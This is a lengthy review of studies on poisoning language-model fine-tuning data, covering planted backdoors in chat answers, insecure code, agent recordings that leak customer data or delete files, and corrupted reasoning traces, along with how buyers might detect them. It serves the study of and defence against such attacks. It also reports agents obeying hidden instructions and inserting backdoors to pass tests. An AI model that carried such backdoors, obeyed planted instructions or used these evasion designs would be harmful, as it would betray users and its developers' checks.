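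In the invented soap example, with 20 poisoned answers about stains and no honest ones, the model fits the data best by naming the soap every time someone asks about stains. Adding 49,000 examples about other subjects leaves this best-fitting rate at 100%, but adding 20 honest answers about stains lowers it to 50%, and adding 180 lowers it to 10%. If the 20 poisoned answers had been scattered across all subjects in the original 1,000 examples, the best-fitting rate would be 2%, and the 49,000 extra examples would reduce it to 0.04%.

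The attack on Biden falls between the two extremes because honest people also write about him. The attack weakened when Yan and colleagues added honest answers about him, although the number of poisoned demonstrations and their share of the whole set stayed the same.

The same idea may partly explain why the planted line of Python code needed about ten times as many poisoned examples as the slant against Biden. The ordinary Alpaca data contains 131 instructions about Python but only seven that mention Biden. With 52 poisoned examples, the ratio of poisoned to clean examples would be about seven to one for Biden but only two to five for Python. This cannot be the whole explanation, since with 520 poisoned examples the line appeared in only 39.6% of answers, although the rate that best fit the training data was about 80%.

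For behaviour without a trigger, it is less clear whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters. Shu and colleagues found that models mentioned McDonald's more often as the poisoned share of the training data rose from 1% to 10%. But the training set always had 52,000 examples, so the number of poisoned examples rose with the share, and either could have caused the increase. Separating the two would require keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed while adding clean data, as Souly and colleagues did for triggered behaviour. The same uncertainty applies to wrong advice that changes a model's general behaviour.

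A developer worried about a backdoor tied to a rare disease would therefore gain little by doubling its general chat data. A few dozen honest answers about the disease from other specialists could help much more. Yan and colleagues suggest varied data as a possible defence, but note that extra data makes training more expensive and that nobody can cover every controversial topic in advance.

### Counts and exposures in the main studies

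The poison count leaves out how many times the model trains on each example. Multiplying the count by the number of epochs gives the total number of exposures.

| Study and planted behaviour | Poison count | Training set | Epochs | Exposures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues: a chosen word in poems | 10 | 1,010 | 6 | 60 | 38.8% on average |
| Souly and colleagues: compliance with harmful requests, Llama | 50 | 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 50 | About 85% |
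| Souly and colleagues: answers in German, GPT-3.5-turbo | 50 to 90 | 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 50 to 90 | 80% |
| Yan and colleagues: negative answers about Biden | 26 | 52,002 | 3 | 78 | 26% |
| Yan and colleagues: negative answers about Biden | 52 | 52,002 | 3 | 156 | 40% |
| Yan and colleagues: a planted line of Python | 520 | 52,002 | 3 | 1,560 | 39.6% |
| Wan and colleagues: favourable labels, clean-label poison | 100 | About 5,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 55.6% |
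| Wan and colleagues: favourable labels, dirty-label poison | 100 | About 5,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 92.8% |
| Shu and colleagues: a brand in any answer | 520 to 5,200 | 52,000 | 3 | 1,560 to 15,600 | Rises with the amount of poison |

The success rates in different rows are not comparable, because the studies defined success differently. One study counted a single mention of a word in a long poem, while another required the model to mislabel a hostile text. The highest possible rate also varies, so 40% is close to the maximum for negative answers about Biden but would be a weak result for a trigger phrase.

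The 38.8% rate for poems isn't comparable to the other rates either. It is an average across 12 models and 16 designs, some of which worked badly, while the other rates mostly come from one model and one way of writing the poison.

Exposures are a better measure than the number of poisoned examples in one respect, because they also reflect how long the developer trains. Wan and colleagues tried early stopping as a defence, which limited the model to 200 exposures. Without it, the success rate rose most sharply between the third and sixth epochs. So 100 poisoned examples can be too few in a short training run but plenty in a longer one.

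But not all exposures are equivalent. Ten examples repeated six times contain less variety than 60 different ones, and the model may partly memorise the repeated prompts instead of learning the general pattern. The poem experiments also used a learning rate ten times as high as the label experiments, and batch sizes ranged from 1 to 128 examples.

LoRA was associated with much higher success rates in Sun and colleagues' experiments, but not in all studies. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, a LoRA model with 7 billion weights gave negative answers about Biden 33.0% of the time, compared with 44.5% for the fully trained model.

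Comparisons within one study are more informative, and several show the attack's success rate rising steeply over a small range of poisoned examples. Sun and colleagues increased the number of poisoned examples from 10 to 20 for a task that turns facts into a story. In the design that planted a singer's name five times, the success rate rose from 4.8% to 28.6%. Finding almost no effect with 10 examples is therefore weak evidence about the effect of 20.

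In attacks that made models fail at any task, Wan and colleagues found that five poisoned examples per poisoned task did almost as much damage as larger numbers. Scores fell by an average of 38.8 points when the trigger appeared. The total number of poisoned examples was much larger than five because the attacks poisoned many tasks.

The studies suggest that a few dozen poisoned examples can plant a simple behaviour if little honest data contradicts it. Behaviours that are harder to infer can take hundreds. Souly and colleagues note that they tested only a narrow range of backdoors, and that more complex behaviour may need more data. Both of their fine-tuning attacks drew on abilities the models already had, since Llama could write compliant answers and GPT-3.5-turbo knew German. Teaching an agent to carry out a long series of harmful actions in one specific situation might be much harder.

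### Does a larger model need fewer?

Larger models usually learn a task from fewer examples. This helps developers, but several early results suggested that it also helps attackers.

Wan and colleagues used 100 dirty-label examples to make a phrase seem favourable. The model with 3 billion weights then had more than twice the misclassification rate of the model with 770 million. The rate barely changed between 3 and 11 billion weights because it was already close to 100%. With clean-label poison, the smallest model reached 24.8%, compared with 55.6% in the main result. Larger models also needed fewer passes through the data to reach the same rate.

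Their other attack, in which the trigger was meant to spoil the model's output on any task, had the opposite result and hurt the larger model less. Scores fell by 36.9 points for the model with 770 million weights and by 25.0 for the one with 11 billion. A larger model may be better at learning that a name signals approval, and less easily disrupted by answers that make no sense.

Shu and colleagues found a similar split among three OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion weights. The larger models adopted the brand more readily, but the middle one learned to refuse harmless requests fastest. Among three models of about 7 billion weights, Llama 2 adopted the brand less readily than the older Llama and OPT when the poison share was 5% or less, so models of similar size can differ because of how their developers built them.

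*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* concluded that larger models are more susceptible. Yan and colleagues got more mixed results. When they trained all the weights, a model with 13 billion parameters was about as easy to turn against Biden as one with 7 billion, and harder to teach the planted line of code. They suggest that the line acted as noise, which a larger model might resist better. But they also trained the larger model for five epochs instead of three and at half the learning rate, so size may not explain the difference.

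Still larger models were fine-tuned with LoRA at a 1% poisoning rate. The table gives the share of negative answers, with the rate for an unpoisoned model in brackets.

| Weights | Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 33.0% (1.5%) | 61.0% (3.0%) | 16.0% (12.5%) |
| 13 billion | 35.5% (1.5%) | 56.5% (4.5%) | 16.5% (14.0%) |
| 30 billion | 39.0% (1.0%) | 65.5% (5.0%) | 21.0% (11.5%) |
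| 65 billion | 40.5% (0.5%) | 72.5% (5.5%) | 28.0% (15.5%) |

The poison affected the largest model most on every topic, although on OpenAI it affected the model with 13 billion weights less than the smallest. The effect on the largest model was only modestly greater than on the smallest, given that the largest is nine times the size. On abortion, the poison hardly affected the smallest model but raised the largest model's rate by 12.5 percentage points.

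In the broadest comparison, Sun and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and the poison's success. They analysed 864 combinations of model, task and poison design, using models with 2 to 32 billion weights. After accounting for the other factors, they found a correlation of 0.05 between size and success, where 1 is a perfect relation. This is too small to distinguish from chance. The task, the length of the response and the number of mentions mattered far more.

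That analysis pools five families of models, and differences between families can hide a trend within them. On poems, the average success rate for the Qwen2 models rose from 30.1% with 3 billion weights to 37.1% with 7 billion and 52.2% with 14 billion, then fell to 47.6% with 32 billion. For the two Qwen3 models, the rate rose from 33.7% to 46.5% as size doubled. It rose slightly with size for Llama, from 41.6% to 43.8%, and fell slightly for Gemma, from 38.4% to 35.8%. These figures are compatible with a weak tendency for larger models to be easier to poison, but each family has too few models to establish one.

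A developer should not expect a larger model to be safer, but the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs does not necessarily fall as models grow. In pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, that number stayed about the same. They still argue that attacks become easier with scale, because a larger body of training data gives an attacker more places to insert poisoned examples. When a developer buys demonstrations, those opportunities depend on how many it buys and how many people write them, and a larger model may not need more demonstrations.

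## What can poisoned coding demonstrations do?

A program can pass functional tests and still leave an opening for an intruder, because those tests only check whether it does what the user asked. Poisoned code can therefore get past a developer who runs every program and rejects any that fails, whoever wrote it, even though code looks like the easiest kind of demonstration to check.

Suppose the task in a demonstration is to write a function that finds a shop's customers by surname. A careless answer pastes whatever the user types into the text of a database query. A safer answer passes it to the database separately, marked as data. Both return the same rows for "Miller", so both pass a test that searches for that name. But the careless version has an injection flaw, which means someone could type text that the database treats as part of the command, and use it to see or delete other people's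 records. The two answers may differ by a few tokens. The careless one is clean-label poison to a buyer who only runs tests, because it passes them, but dirty-label poison to a security engineer who reads the code and can see the flaw.

### How often working code is insecure

Unpoisoned models also often write vulnerable code. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 programming tasks. The task descriptions never mentioned security, but hidden tests checked both function and security. Six leading coding agents (models that edit files and run commands on their own) passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but passed both sets of tests on only 16.4% to 25.1%. These ranges imply that about two thirds or more of each agent's working solutions were vulnerable.

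Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, found much the same with older models and 186 requests for new features. The best agent's solutions worked 57% of the time, and 79.3% of the working ones were vulnerable. Warning the agents about possible weaknesses made their code more secure but lowered functional correctness by seven points.

Ordinary code is probably safer than these figures suggest. Both teams chose tasks where human programmers had already made a security mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured large projects with complicated fixes. Some tasks also depended on a policy that the description didn't state, and agents almost never got those right.

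Letting a model test its code can make the code less secure. In *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), attacks on web code written by the MiniMax-2.5 model succeeded 25% of the time when the model had no tests, and 42% when it could revise its code until the tests passed. The study also describes three programs by another model that passed every public test, but 22 of the 25 conclusive attacks on them succeeded.

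This carelessness helps an attacker. A flawed demonstration doesn't look like sabotage, because an honest contractor in a hurry or the contractor's chatbot could have made the same mistake. Honest data also dilutes the poison less than you would expect from its volume, because only answers that avoid the flaw teach the model to avoid it.

### From code completion to instructions

Research on poisoned code began with autocompletion, in which a model suggests code as a programmer types. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) added a few specially written files to the public code from which such models learn. They tested GPT-2 and a completion system called Pythia (unrelated to the later language model). The poisoned models became more likely to suggest insecure code, such as a weak form of encryption. In a targeted version of the attack, the insecure suggestion was much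 more likely in files from one chosen project or programmer. Existing defences were largely ineffective.

In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) object that this backdoor would be easy to notice because it activated whenever a program used encryption. The objection applies better to the untargeted version than to the targeted one.

Two later attacks were designed to get poisoned files past a developer's checks. TrojanPuzzle (2023) arranged its files so that checks on the running code would miss the insecure examples. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes this approach as highly effective. CodeBreaker (2024) used a language model to write insecure code that could pass static analysis, which automatically searches for known faults without running the program.

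*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that CodeBreaker's backdoor data consists of pairs of files, one with secure code and the other with an insecure function in the same place. The secure files keep the flaw tied to its trigger, as the counterexamples do in the two-word attack of Huang and colleagues. An attacker who wants the flaw to appear without any trigger leaves out the secure files.

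The scanning study also suggests a test for a finished model. For each vulnerability, it uses 20 prompts that normally lead a model to write secure code. Insecure answers to these prompts are a warning sign, whereas insecure answers to arbitrary prompts might only reflect mistakes that models ordinarily make.

In all this early work, the attacker altered files of the kind that anyone can publish, and the models learned to continue them. A contractor's code, by contrast, has to answer a particular request, and the buyer pays for it only if it does. The changes an attacker must make, and what a check would find, depend on whether the supplier sells single answers, repository tasks or recordings of agents.

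### Single code answers

When a demonstration is a single answer, the attacker needs to change only a few lines of it, plus the prompt if the flaw needs a trigger. Yan and colleagues planted a harmless print statement in Python programs and showed that SFT on such pairs can teach a model to add code nobody requested. Functional tests usually run ordinary inputs, so they miss security flaws. In an example from *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), an AI system had to repair code that built a command from outside input, and the repair passed because the tests contained only harmless inputs.

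Static analysis does better if the flaw matches a known pattern. But Wu and colleagues chose not to grade code this way, because such tools check for patterns rather than what the program does. The tools can also raise false alarms, so in the study of hidden vulnerabilities, people reviewed every suspicious repair before counting it as a failure.

Tran and colleagues planted flaws in models trained to follow coding instructions, using the layout of the existing code as the trigger. Many programmers run tools that give all their code a uniform layout, so an attacker could target everyone who uses a certain layout without typing anything into their prompts. The researchers first trained each model to continue code in the layout it was given, then trained it to write flawed code when that layout matched the trigger. In up to 95% of triggered cases, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights wrote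 code that failed to check its input properly. The model's scores on two standard programming tests fell by less than 6%.

This attack took far more data than a dishonest contractor could supply. The poisoned training sets had between 13,638 and 32,706 samples, depending on the weakness. The researchers had first tried vulnerable code from public projects, but it was too low in quality and too varied to work. They also controlled all of the training, because in their scenario the attacker publishes a finished model. The result shows that code layout can serve as a trigger, but it doesn't show that fifty poisoned answers would be enough.

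A buyer could also have caught much of this poison by running CodeQL, a static analysis tool, on the same complete scripts. Tran and colleagues used CodeQL to decide which of their scripts counted as vulnerable, so the buyer would have seen the same warnings. Reformatting every delivered program to one layout would remove the trigger but not the flawed answers, and a model trained on those answers might then write the flaw for everyone, though less often.

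*SafeTune* (2026) comes closer to ordinary fine-tuning. Its models trained on pairs of prompts and hardware code, which describes a chip's circuits, and some pairs contained sabotaged designs. Without filtering, the attack success rate was 94% for a Qwen model with 14 billion weights and 96% for a CodeLlama model with 13 billion. A flaw in a manufactured chip is harder to correct than one in a web page, and fewer people are qualified to review hardware code.

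Training a model on answers that contain insecure code can also make it behave worse in conversations unrelated to programming.

### Repository tasks with tests

A repository task is a larger product that contains a whole codebase, a request such as a new feature, a reference solution and a set of tests. The developer can train the model on the solution directly, or let the model attempt the task and use the tests to score the attempt in reinforcement learning.

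To poison the solution, the attacker has to add a flaw while keeping the tests passing. A reviewer looking for the flaw would have a lot of code to read. In the tasks of Zhao and colleagues, the average codebase had 236,000 lines, the average solution had 175 lines, and correcting the vulnerability involved about 30 lines. If the supplier writes both the solution and the tests, nothing in the package has to run the flawed code.

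Separate security tests would help, but good ones are hard to write. Five security experts who worked with Wu and colleagues examined an existing collection of tests and judged it unfit for grading. Many of the tests checked the program's text instead of its behaviour, and some could be passed just by adding certain comments. The experts rewrote them so that each security test attacks the program. They accepted a new set only if the vulnerable version of the program passed the functional tests and failed the security test, while the corrected version passed both.

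*AuraForge* (2026) automates much of this. One AI agent uses public records to research a vulnerability. A second writes tests and confirms that they fail on the vulnerable code and pass on the corrected code. The system keeps only newly added test files, so the tests can't alter the program they check.

Both methods start from a known vulnerability with a known correction. The buyer of a poisoned task has only the flawed solution, without a description of the flaw. The buyer can still test for weaknesses typical of each kind of task, such as injection in database code, but these tests could miss a flaw specific to one project's rules.

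A supplier could also corrupt the tests themselves. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) studied agents that rewrite their own tools and instructions to score better on a set of programming tasks. When a backdoor was optional, neither of the two models tested evolved tools that inserted it. When hidden tests required the backdoor, the best-scoring agent put it into 12 of 30 new solutions. These agents didn't learn through SFT, so the 40% rate is weak evidence about the effect of bought demonstrations. But reinforcement learning would create a similar incentive if the supplier's tests were used to calculate the score. A buyer can look for corrupted tests by having a trusted engineer solve a few tasks independently, because a sound solution would fail a test that requires a flaw.

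### Recordings of agents at work

An agent recording includes every command the agent ran, so an attacker can leave the finished program unchanged and alter only an intermediate step, for example by adding a command that sends a password to an outside server. Functional tests and static analysis of the final code would miss the attack because the harmful command isn't in that code.

According to *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), current recipes for training coding agents keep a recording if the final tests pass, a check that doesn't measure the quality of individual steps.

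In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of poison on shop customer-service agents and on agents that use websites. Neither task is programming, but the threat model resembles buying training data, since the attacker poses as a data provider and doesn't control training. In the customer-service recordings, a tool returned data containing an ordinary-looking privacy notice. The agent then sent the customer's details to an outside server and carried on with the task.

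The clean training data was about 4,000 samples from successful customer-service sessions. Adding 40 poisoned samples had no effect, and adding 80 gave an attack success rate of about 1%. With 100, the rate was 97.1%. For the web agents, which had 45,000 clean samples, 225 was the smallest number of poisoned samples that had any effect, and 454 gave a rate of 99.1%. The web samples were single steps, not whole sessions, so the two sets of counts aren't directly comparable.

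The steep rise fits the pattern of the simpler backdoors, but it depended on the model. The table gives results for two Qwen models on customer service, with 200 poisoned samples at the 5% rate.

| Training | Attack success, 3 billion weights | Tasks completed | Attack success, 7 billion weights | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 9.0% | – | 22.6% |
| Clean data | – | 36.8% | – | 41.7% |
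| 5% poison | 47.0% | 33.0% | 99.7% | 35.4% |
| 25% poison | 99.7% | 34.5% | 100% | 36.5% |
| 50% poison | 100% | 29.6% | 100% | 39.1% |

In Boisvert and colleagues' table, all six poisoned models completed fewer tasks than the model of the same size trained on clean data, by between 2.3 and 7.2 percentage points. Most of these gaps are individually small enough to be chance, but all six are in the same direction, so the table doesn't quite support the paper's conclusion that the poisoned agents did their ordinary work as well as clean ones. A developer still might not notice the difference, because it would have no clean version to compare with and would see a large improvement over the model it started from.

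The planted action has to fit the task to stay hidden. When the researchers trained the web agent to visit an attacker's website instead of leaking data, the attack succeeded 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. A natural-sounding trigger also worked better. At a 5% poison rate, a passage about accessibility activated the behaviour 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a string of random-looking codes of the same length.

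The backdoor also carried over from shop tasks to airline tasks. After training on shop recordings, 5% of which were poisoned, agents with 7 billion parameters leaked data in airline tasks 82.1% of the time, compared with only 1.0% for agents with 3 billion. Li and colleagues likewise found that the success of fine-tuning attacks depends heavily on the model and doesn't rise steadily with size.

### What screening finds in a recording

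Boisvert and colleagues ran four guard models, which are trained to flag harmful content, over the poisoned samples. None caught more than 7.8% of them. The one that flagged the most also flagged 51.8% of the clean customer-service data, apparently because it reacted to addresses and card numbers, which are normal in that data.

A much simpler check might have worked: listing every function call and asking what each one contributed to the task. In a poisoned recording that the paper reproduces, the function's name makes it clear that it sends data to a web address, so a reviewer doing this check would probably have questioned it. Guard models check for harmful content, and a well-formed request to send data isn't harmful in every context.

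An honest supplier can also deliver this kind of poison. Many recordings come from AI agents, and an agent may visit a page with hidden instructions and obey them during the recording. Boisvert and colleagues simulated this by planting instructions in the websites and tools that a recording agent used. Student models trained on the recordings obeyed the same instructions 100% of the time in customer service, compared with 17% without this training, and 91.7% of the time on the web, compared with 41%.

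One guard model did catch 69.3% of these poisoned web samples, with no false alarms. That would leave about 380 of the 1,242. Boisvert and colleagues consider this more than enough for an attack, since 225 had some effect in the earlier experiment. But the attack barely worked with 225, and the next count they report is 454, so the outcome with 380 is uncertain.

### Poisoned recordings of coding agents

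In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) carried out a comparable attack on coding agents. The planted actions were deleting the project's files, sending the user's commands to an outsider, and opening the computer to remote control. The trigger was a made-up keyword that the agent came across in a file or file name while doing another task.

The researchers recorded a large Qwen model as it solved about 2,400 programming tasks, then trained Qwen models with 4 billion and 9 billion weights on the recordings. They also paired each poisoned recording with a matching clean one that lacked the trigger. They report poison rates of 25% and 50%, but these are relative to the number of clean recordings, excluding the matching ones. Poisoned recordings made up about 17% and 25% of the full training sets.

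On tasks like those in training, the attack succeeded at least 85.9% of the time at both shares. On five unfamiliar codebases, it succeeded 32.7% to 63.4% of the time at the lower share and 84.1% to 94.8% at the higher one. Planted actions almost never appeared without the trigger.

The attack's success also depended on the harness, the program that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. In Claude Code, the Anthropic harness used to make the training recordings, the attack succeeded 97% of the time for the smaller model and 91% for the larger. In OpenAI's Codex, which formats commands differently, the rates were 37.3% and 63.0%. A contractor who doesn't know which harness the client uses could face the same drop in success.

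Ordinary performance fell after fine-tuning. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the smaller model's score dropped from 42.9% to 38.1% and the larger model's from 54.3% to 47.4%. Syros and colleagues attribute the drop to planting the backdoor, but they don't report results for a model trained on the clean recordings alone. They cite earlier work in which clean fine-tuning lowered small coding models' scores by about five points, so training on the recordings may explain much of the drop even without the backdoor. The poisoned models also ran out of time more often, perhaps because they had copied the larger model's long-winded reasoning.

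Syros and colleagues conclude that coding agents are harder to poison than chat models and need more than a few bad examples, but their results don't establish this because they tested no poisoned share below 17%. Boisvert and colleagues needed only 100 poisoned samples, but they updated all the model's weights, used a natural-sounding trigger, and tested mostly on the kind of task used in training. Syros and colleagues used LoRA, chose an artificial keyword as the trigger, and tested on unfamiliar projects, any of which could have made the attack harder.

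In other respects, the coding attackers had advantages that a supplier would lack. They planned to publish the finished model, so they controlled all of training. On poisoned recordings, they calculated the loss only from the malicious step onwards, which stopped the earlier steps from diluting the malicious training signal. A developer who bought the recordings would normally train on all of the agent's steps.

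The poison was also conspicuous, because on unfamiliar projects it worked only if the agent's recorded reasoning mentioned the trigger and the planted command. When the researchers removed those remarks, the success rate fell to 1% or less. A supplier who wanted the poison to work on unfamiliar projects would therefore have to deliver recordings that include the remarks.

A developer could look for less obvious poison by replaying each recording on an isolated computer and logging every outside connection and every file changed. These logs are harder to review for programming than for customer service. A shop's agent has little reason to contact an unknown server, but a coding agent routinely downloads software and runs unfamiliar scripts. A reviewer has to decide which of those steps the task needed.

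## What can poisoned reasoning traces do?

The written reasoning in a demonstration can matter as much as the action or answer that follows it, as Syros and colleagues found with coding agents. Demonstrations for maths and science often consist of a question, a reasoning trace and a final answer. A buyer can check the short answer against a known solution, but few people will read the whole trace. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) note in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* that traces are often 4,096 to 20,000 tokens long and that unpoisoned ones contain detours and mistakes.

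For a question x, a trace r and an answer a, the SFT loss splits into two sums:

L = − Σ log p(rᵢ | x, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁) − Σ log p(aⱼ | x, r, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁)

The first sum trains the model to reason about the question, and the second trains it to answer given the question and the trace. If a trace has 5,000 tokens and the answer has 100, about 98% of the terms come from the trace, and checking the answer covers only the other 2%.

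### Attacks that also change the question or the answer

In ShadowCoT, an attack from 2025, each poisoned example has a trigger in the question, a corrupted reasoning trace, and a wrong answer that matches the trace, according to Foerster and colleagues. The trained model then reaches false conclusions through steps that look logical. A buyer who knows the right answers would reject these examples.

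In *BadReasoner*, Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025) made the traces longer but kept the answers correct. They added a keyword to the end of a question once or twice, and had a language model add the same number of extra steps to the trace, such as checking the result again. Repeating the keyword more times produces more reasoning. When the keyword appeared twice, the five models they tested wrote traces 2.9 to 5.8 times as long as those of models trained on clean data.

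The extra steps often helped. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, the keyword made every poisoned model 20 to 36 percentage points more accurate than its clean counterpart. The clean training traces were mostly under 500 tokens long, so they had probably taught these models to reason too briefly, and the keyword partly corrected this. Yi and colleagues assumed an attacker who publishes a finished model and then sends it questions containing the keyword to waste the operator's computing time.

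The attacker in *BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) can only change part of the training data, as a supplier could. The trigger is an oddly formal request to check the reasoning, and the poisoned trace begins with a long passage of fluent but empty deliberation. The researchers used 500 training examples and poisoned between 50 and 200 of them. With 50 poisoned examples, the trigger made traces on MATH-500 about 17 times as long for a model with 7 billion weights and 10 times as long for one with 32 billion. For the larger model, a typical response grew from about 300 tokens to about 10,000, and the time to generate it rose from 5 to 10 seconds to 3 to 5 minutes.

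The evidence that the answers stay correct is weaker. Each setting had only 15 test questions, and the researchers removed outliers. On school maths problems, the trigger changed the accuracy of two of the smaller models by more than 80%, almost certainly for the worse, but did not change the accuracy of the two largest.

A buyer could easily detect this poison by measuring the length of the traces. A search for repeated text would also find it, because the method puts the same passage in front of every poisoned trace.

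Two other studies left both the question and the answer unchanged: one by Foerster and colleagues, and *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026).

| Attack | Question | Trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowCoT | Trigger added | Corrupted | Wrong |
| Yi and colleagues | Keyword added once or twice | Lengthened | Unchanged |
| *BadThink* | Formal request added | Lengthened | Unchanged |
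| Foerster and colleagues | Unchanged | Diverted to another problem | Unchanged |
| *Thought-Transfer* | Unchanged | Planted content woven in | Unchanged |

### Traces that wander off to another problem

Foerster and colleagues began with four similar maths problems, each of which involves finding the remainder when a large product is divided by 1,000. The product is the factorial of x (1 × 2 × … × x) or the first x Fibonacci, Lucas or Mersenne numbers multiplied together.

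In a poisoned demonstration about factorials, the trace starts normally, but after a few sentences it switches to a false claim that the problem is equivalent to one about Fibonacci numbers, followed by a solution to that problem. The final answer is still correct for the factorial question. Other demonstrations lead from Fibonacci to Lucas numbers, or from Lucas to Mersenne numbers. No single demonstration contains the whole route from factorials to Mersenne numbers, so the model has to combine the steps itself. The problem itself is the trigger, however the user words it, so there is no trigger phrase.

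The researchers added 30 to 210 of these demonstrations to s1K, a published set of 1,000 high-quality reasoning examples. They used LoRA to train a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on the mixture for ten epochs, then tested it on 100 new values of x for each problem. A trace counted as diverted only if it ended on a different problem from the one in the question.

| Poisoned demonstrations | Poison share | Diverted traces | Diverted answers | Correct answers |
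|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.9% | 0% | 0% | 73.00% |
| 60 | 5.7% | 10.25% | 3.25% | 67.00% |
| 90 | 8.3% | 23.75% | 5.50% | 67.25% |
| 120 | 10.7% | 30.75% | 4.50% | 66.00% |
| 150 | 13.0% | 58.00% | 11.75% | 67.50% |
| 180 | 15.3% | 57.50% | 13.00% | 66.75% |
| 210 | 17.4% | 63.75% | 14.00% | 68.00% |

(The original tables label the sets as if there were four links rather than three, but the poison shares in the paper fit three.)

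The poison changed the traces as intended. Excluding questions about Mersenne numbers, which have no onward link and made up a quarter of the test, the highest rate of diverted traces was 85%. The answers changed much less, and the share of correct ones hardly changed between 60 and 210 poisoned demonstrations. That share slightly overstates how often the model solved the right problem, because the factorial and Fibonacci problems both have the answer zero for many values of x, so a model can solve the wrong one and still give the correct answer.

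Splitting the poison across several demonstrations achieved little. The model joined two links in at most 9% of the traces where it could have, and completed the whole chain in at most 3%. Results were similar on two sets of programming problems with 210 poisoned demonstrations, where about 41% and 36% of traces strayed from the problem but only about 9% and 8% of answers did.

### Why the answers stayed correct

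Foerster and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model can notice that its trace has gone wrong and correct itself, but this happened rarely. In the set-up with the most poison, the model openly debated the mismatch in only 17 of 680 traces. More often, it worked through the Fibonacci problem in its trace and then answered the factorial question as if the trace did not exist.

They also suggest that the model's answers depend less on its written reasoning than they appear to. The second sum in the loss explains why that would be true here. In every poisoned demonstration, the trace contains a solution to the wrong problem and the answer doesn't depend on it, so training rewards the model for ignoring such traces. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge this effect but also describe the outcome as a robustness that emerges from the model's reasoning abilities.

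One of their experiments favours the simpler explanation. They changed the answers to match the diverted traces, but only in demonstrations of the last link in the chain. The model then gave diverted answers to 84% of questions on that link, compared with an average of 14% on the first two links, where the demonstrations still had correct answers. The model could follow a planted trace to a wrong answer if the demonstrations had taught it to. The attacker keeps the answers correct to get the poison past a buyer's checks, but those correct answers also protect the model.

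The questions and answers were clean, but the poison was easier to spot than this implies. In the main experiments, a short string of random characters marked where each trace changed course, and the model learned to treat it as a signal to switch. Without the string, the share of diverted traces fell from 63.75% to 50%. Adding the string to the start of the answer as well raised the share of diverted answers from 14% to 19.25%, but a reviewer would almost certainly notice it there.

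### A textbook recommendation inside a chemistry problem

In *Thought-Transfer*, a paper by four of the same researchers and others, the planted content did reach the trained model's answers. Chaudhari and colleagues took ten organic chemistry problems from s1K, 1% of the set, and rewrote only their traces. In one version, the trace includes useful passages from a fictitious textbook, while the answer is correct and doesn't mention the book.

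After three epochs on the full set of 1,000 examples, a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters recommended the book in 79.0% of its answers to new questions about what to read on organic chemistry, averaged over three training runs. The model never mentioned the book when asked about other subjects, such as physics and maths.

Chaudhari and colleagues created the planted content by having a reasoning model answer questions in the field they wanted to influence, with a hidden instruction to recommend the book. They then added the reasoning from those answers to the chemistry traces in one of two ways. The simpler way was to append it, with a sentence in which the model seems to remember a second question. The other was to have a language model blend the two traces into one. Both methods worked about equally well for promoting the book, but blending was better for planting a false idea (43.0%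 versus 34.3%), so the researchers used it for the remaining experiments.

The researchers tried three kinds of goal: recommending a product, teaching a false idea, and making code unsafe. For the coding test, they altered 200 of 20,000 programming examples, again 1%, from a public collection, Open Thoughts. The poisoned model wrote code that imported a library whose name differs by one character from that of a popular tool for reading web pages. An attacker could publish harmful code under that name.

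| Planted behaviour | Altered traces | Test questions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend a fictitious textbook | 10, organic chemistry | Organic chemistry reading | 79.0% |
| Claim that only benzene-like molecules are aromatic | 10, organic chemistry | Aromaticity | 43.0% |
| Recommend a particular VPN service | 10, organic chemistry | Online privacy | 69.0% |
| Claim that a VPN makes users completely anonymous | 10, organic chemistry | Online privacy | 22.0% |
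| Import an unverified library | 200, varied programming | Reading web pages with Python | 98% |

Only two of the five attacks reached the success rate of over 70% given in the paper's summary. The attacks that taught false ideas succeeded much less often than those that planted recommendations. Chaudhari and colleagues think this is because the model had already learned the truth in pretraining, but probably hadn't learned to strongly favor any one VPN service.

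Letting the model reason for longer before answering did not reliably help. The recommendation rate stayed at about 80%. The false idea became 12 percentage points less common as the reasoning limit rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens, but became more common again at limits of 4,096 tokens or more.

The attack worked better on larger models in a test of four sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion weights. In a separate test, a 3-billion-weight model still showed the planted behaviour 60% of the time.

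The model doesn't have to infer anything about privacy from chemistry, although the study's title suggests that a habit learned in chemistry carries over to online privacy. The poisoned chemistry traces already contain reasoning about privacy that recommends the VPN, where nobody would look for it. In the appended version, a chemistry trace includes an entire discussion of a privacy question, with the advice to use the VPN. The blended version compares protecting a chemical reaction with protecting research data, and brings in the VPN there.

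### Why one attack reached the answers and the other seldom did

Both studies used the same 1,000 examples, and the less successful attack used far more poison.

| | Foerster and colleagues | Chaudhari and colleagues, chemistry traces |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned demonstrations | 30 to 210 | 10 |
| Epochs | 10 | 3 |
| Exposures to poison | 300 to 2,100 | 30 |
| Model | Qwen, 32 billion weights, LoRA | Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights |
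| Test questions | The poisoned problems, with new numbers | A type of question missing from the training set |
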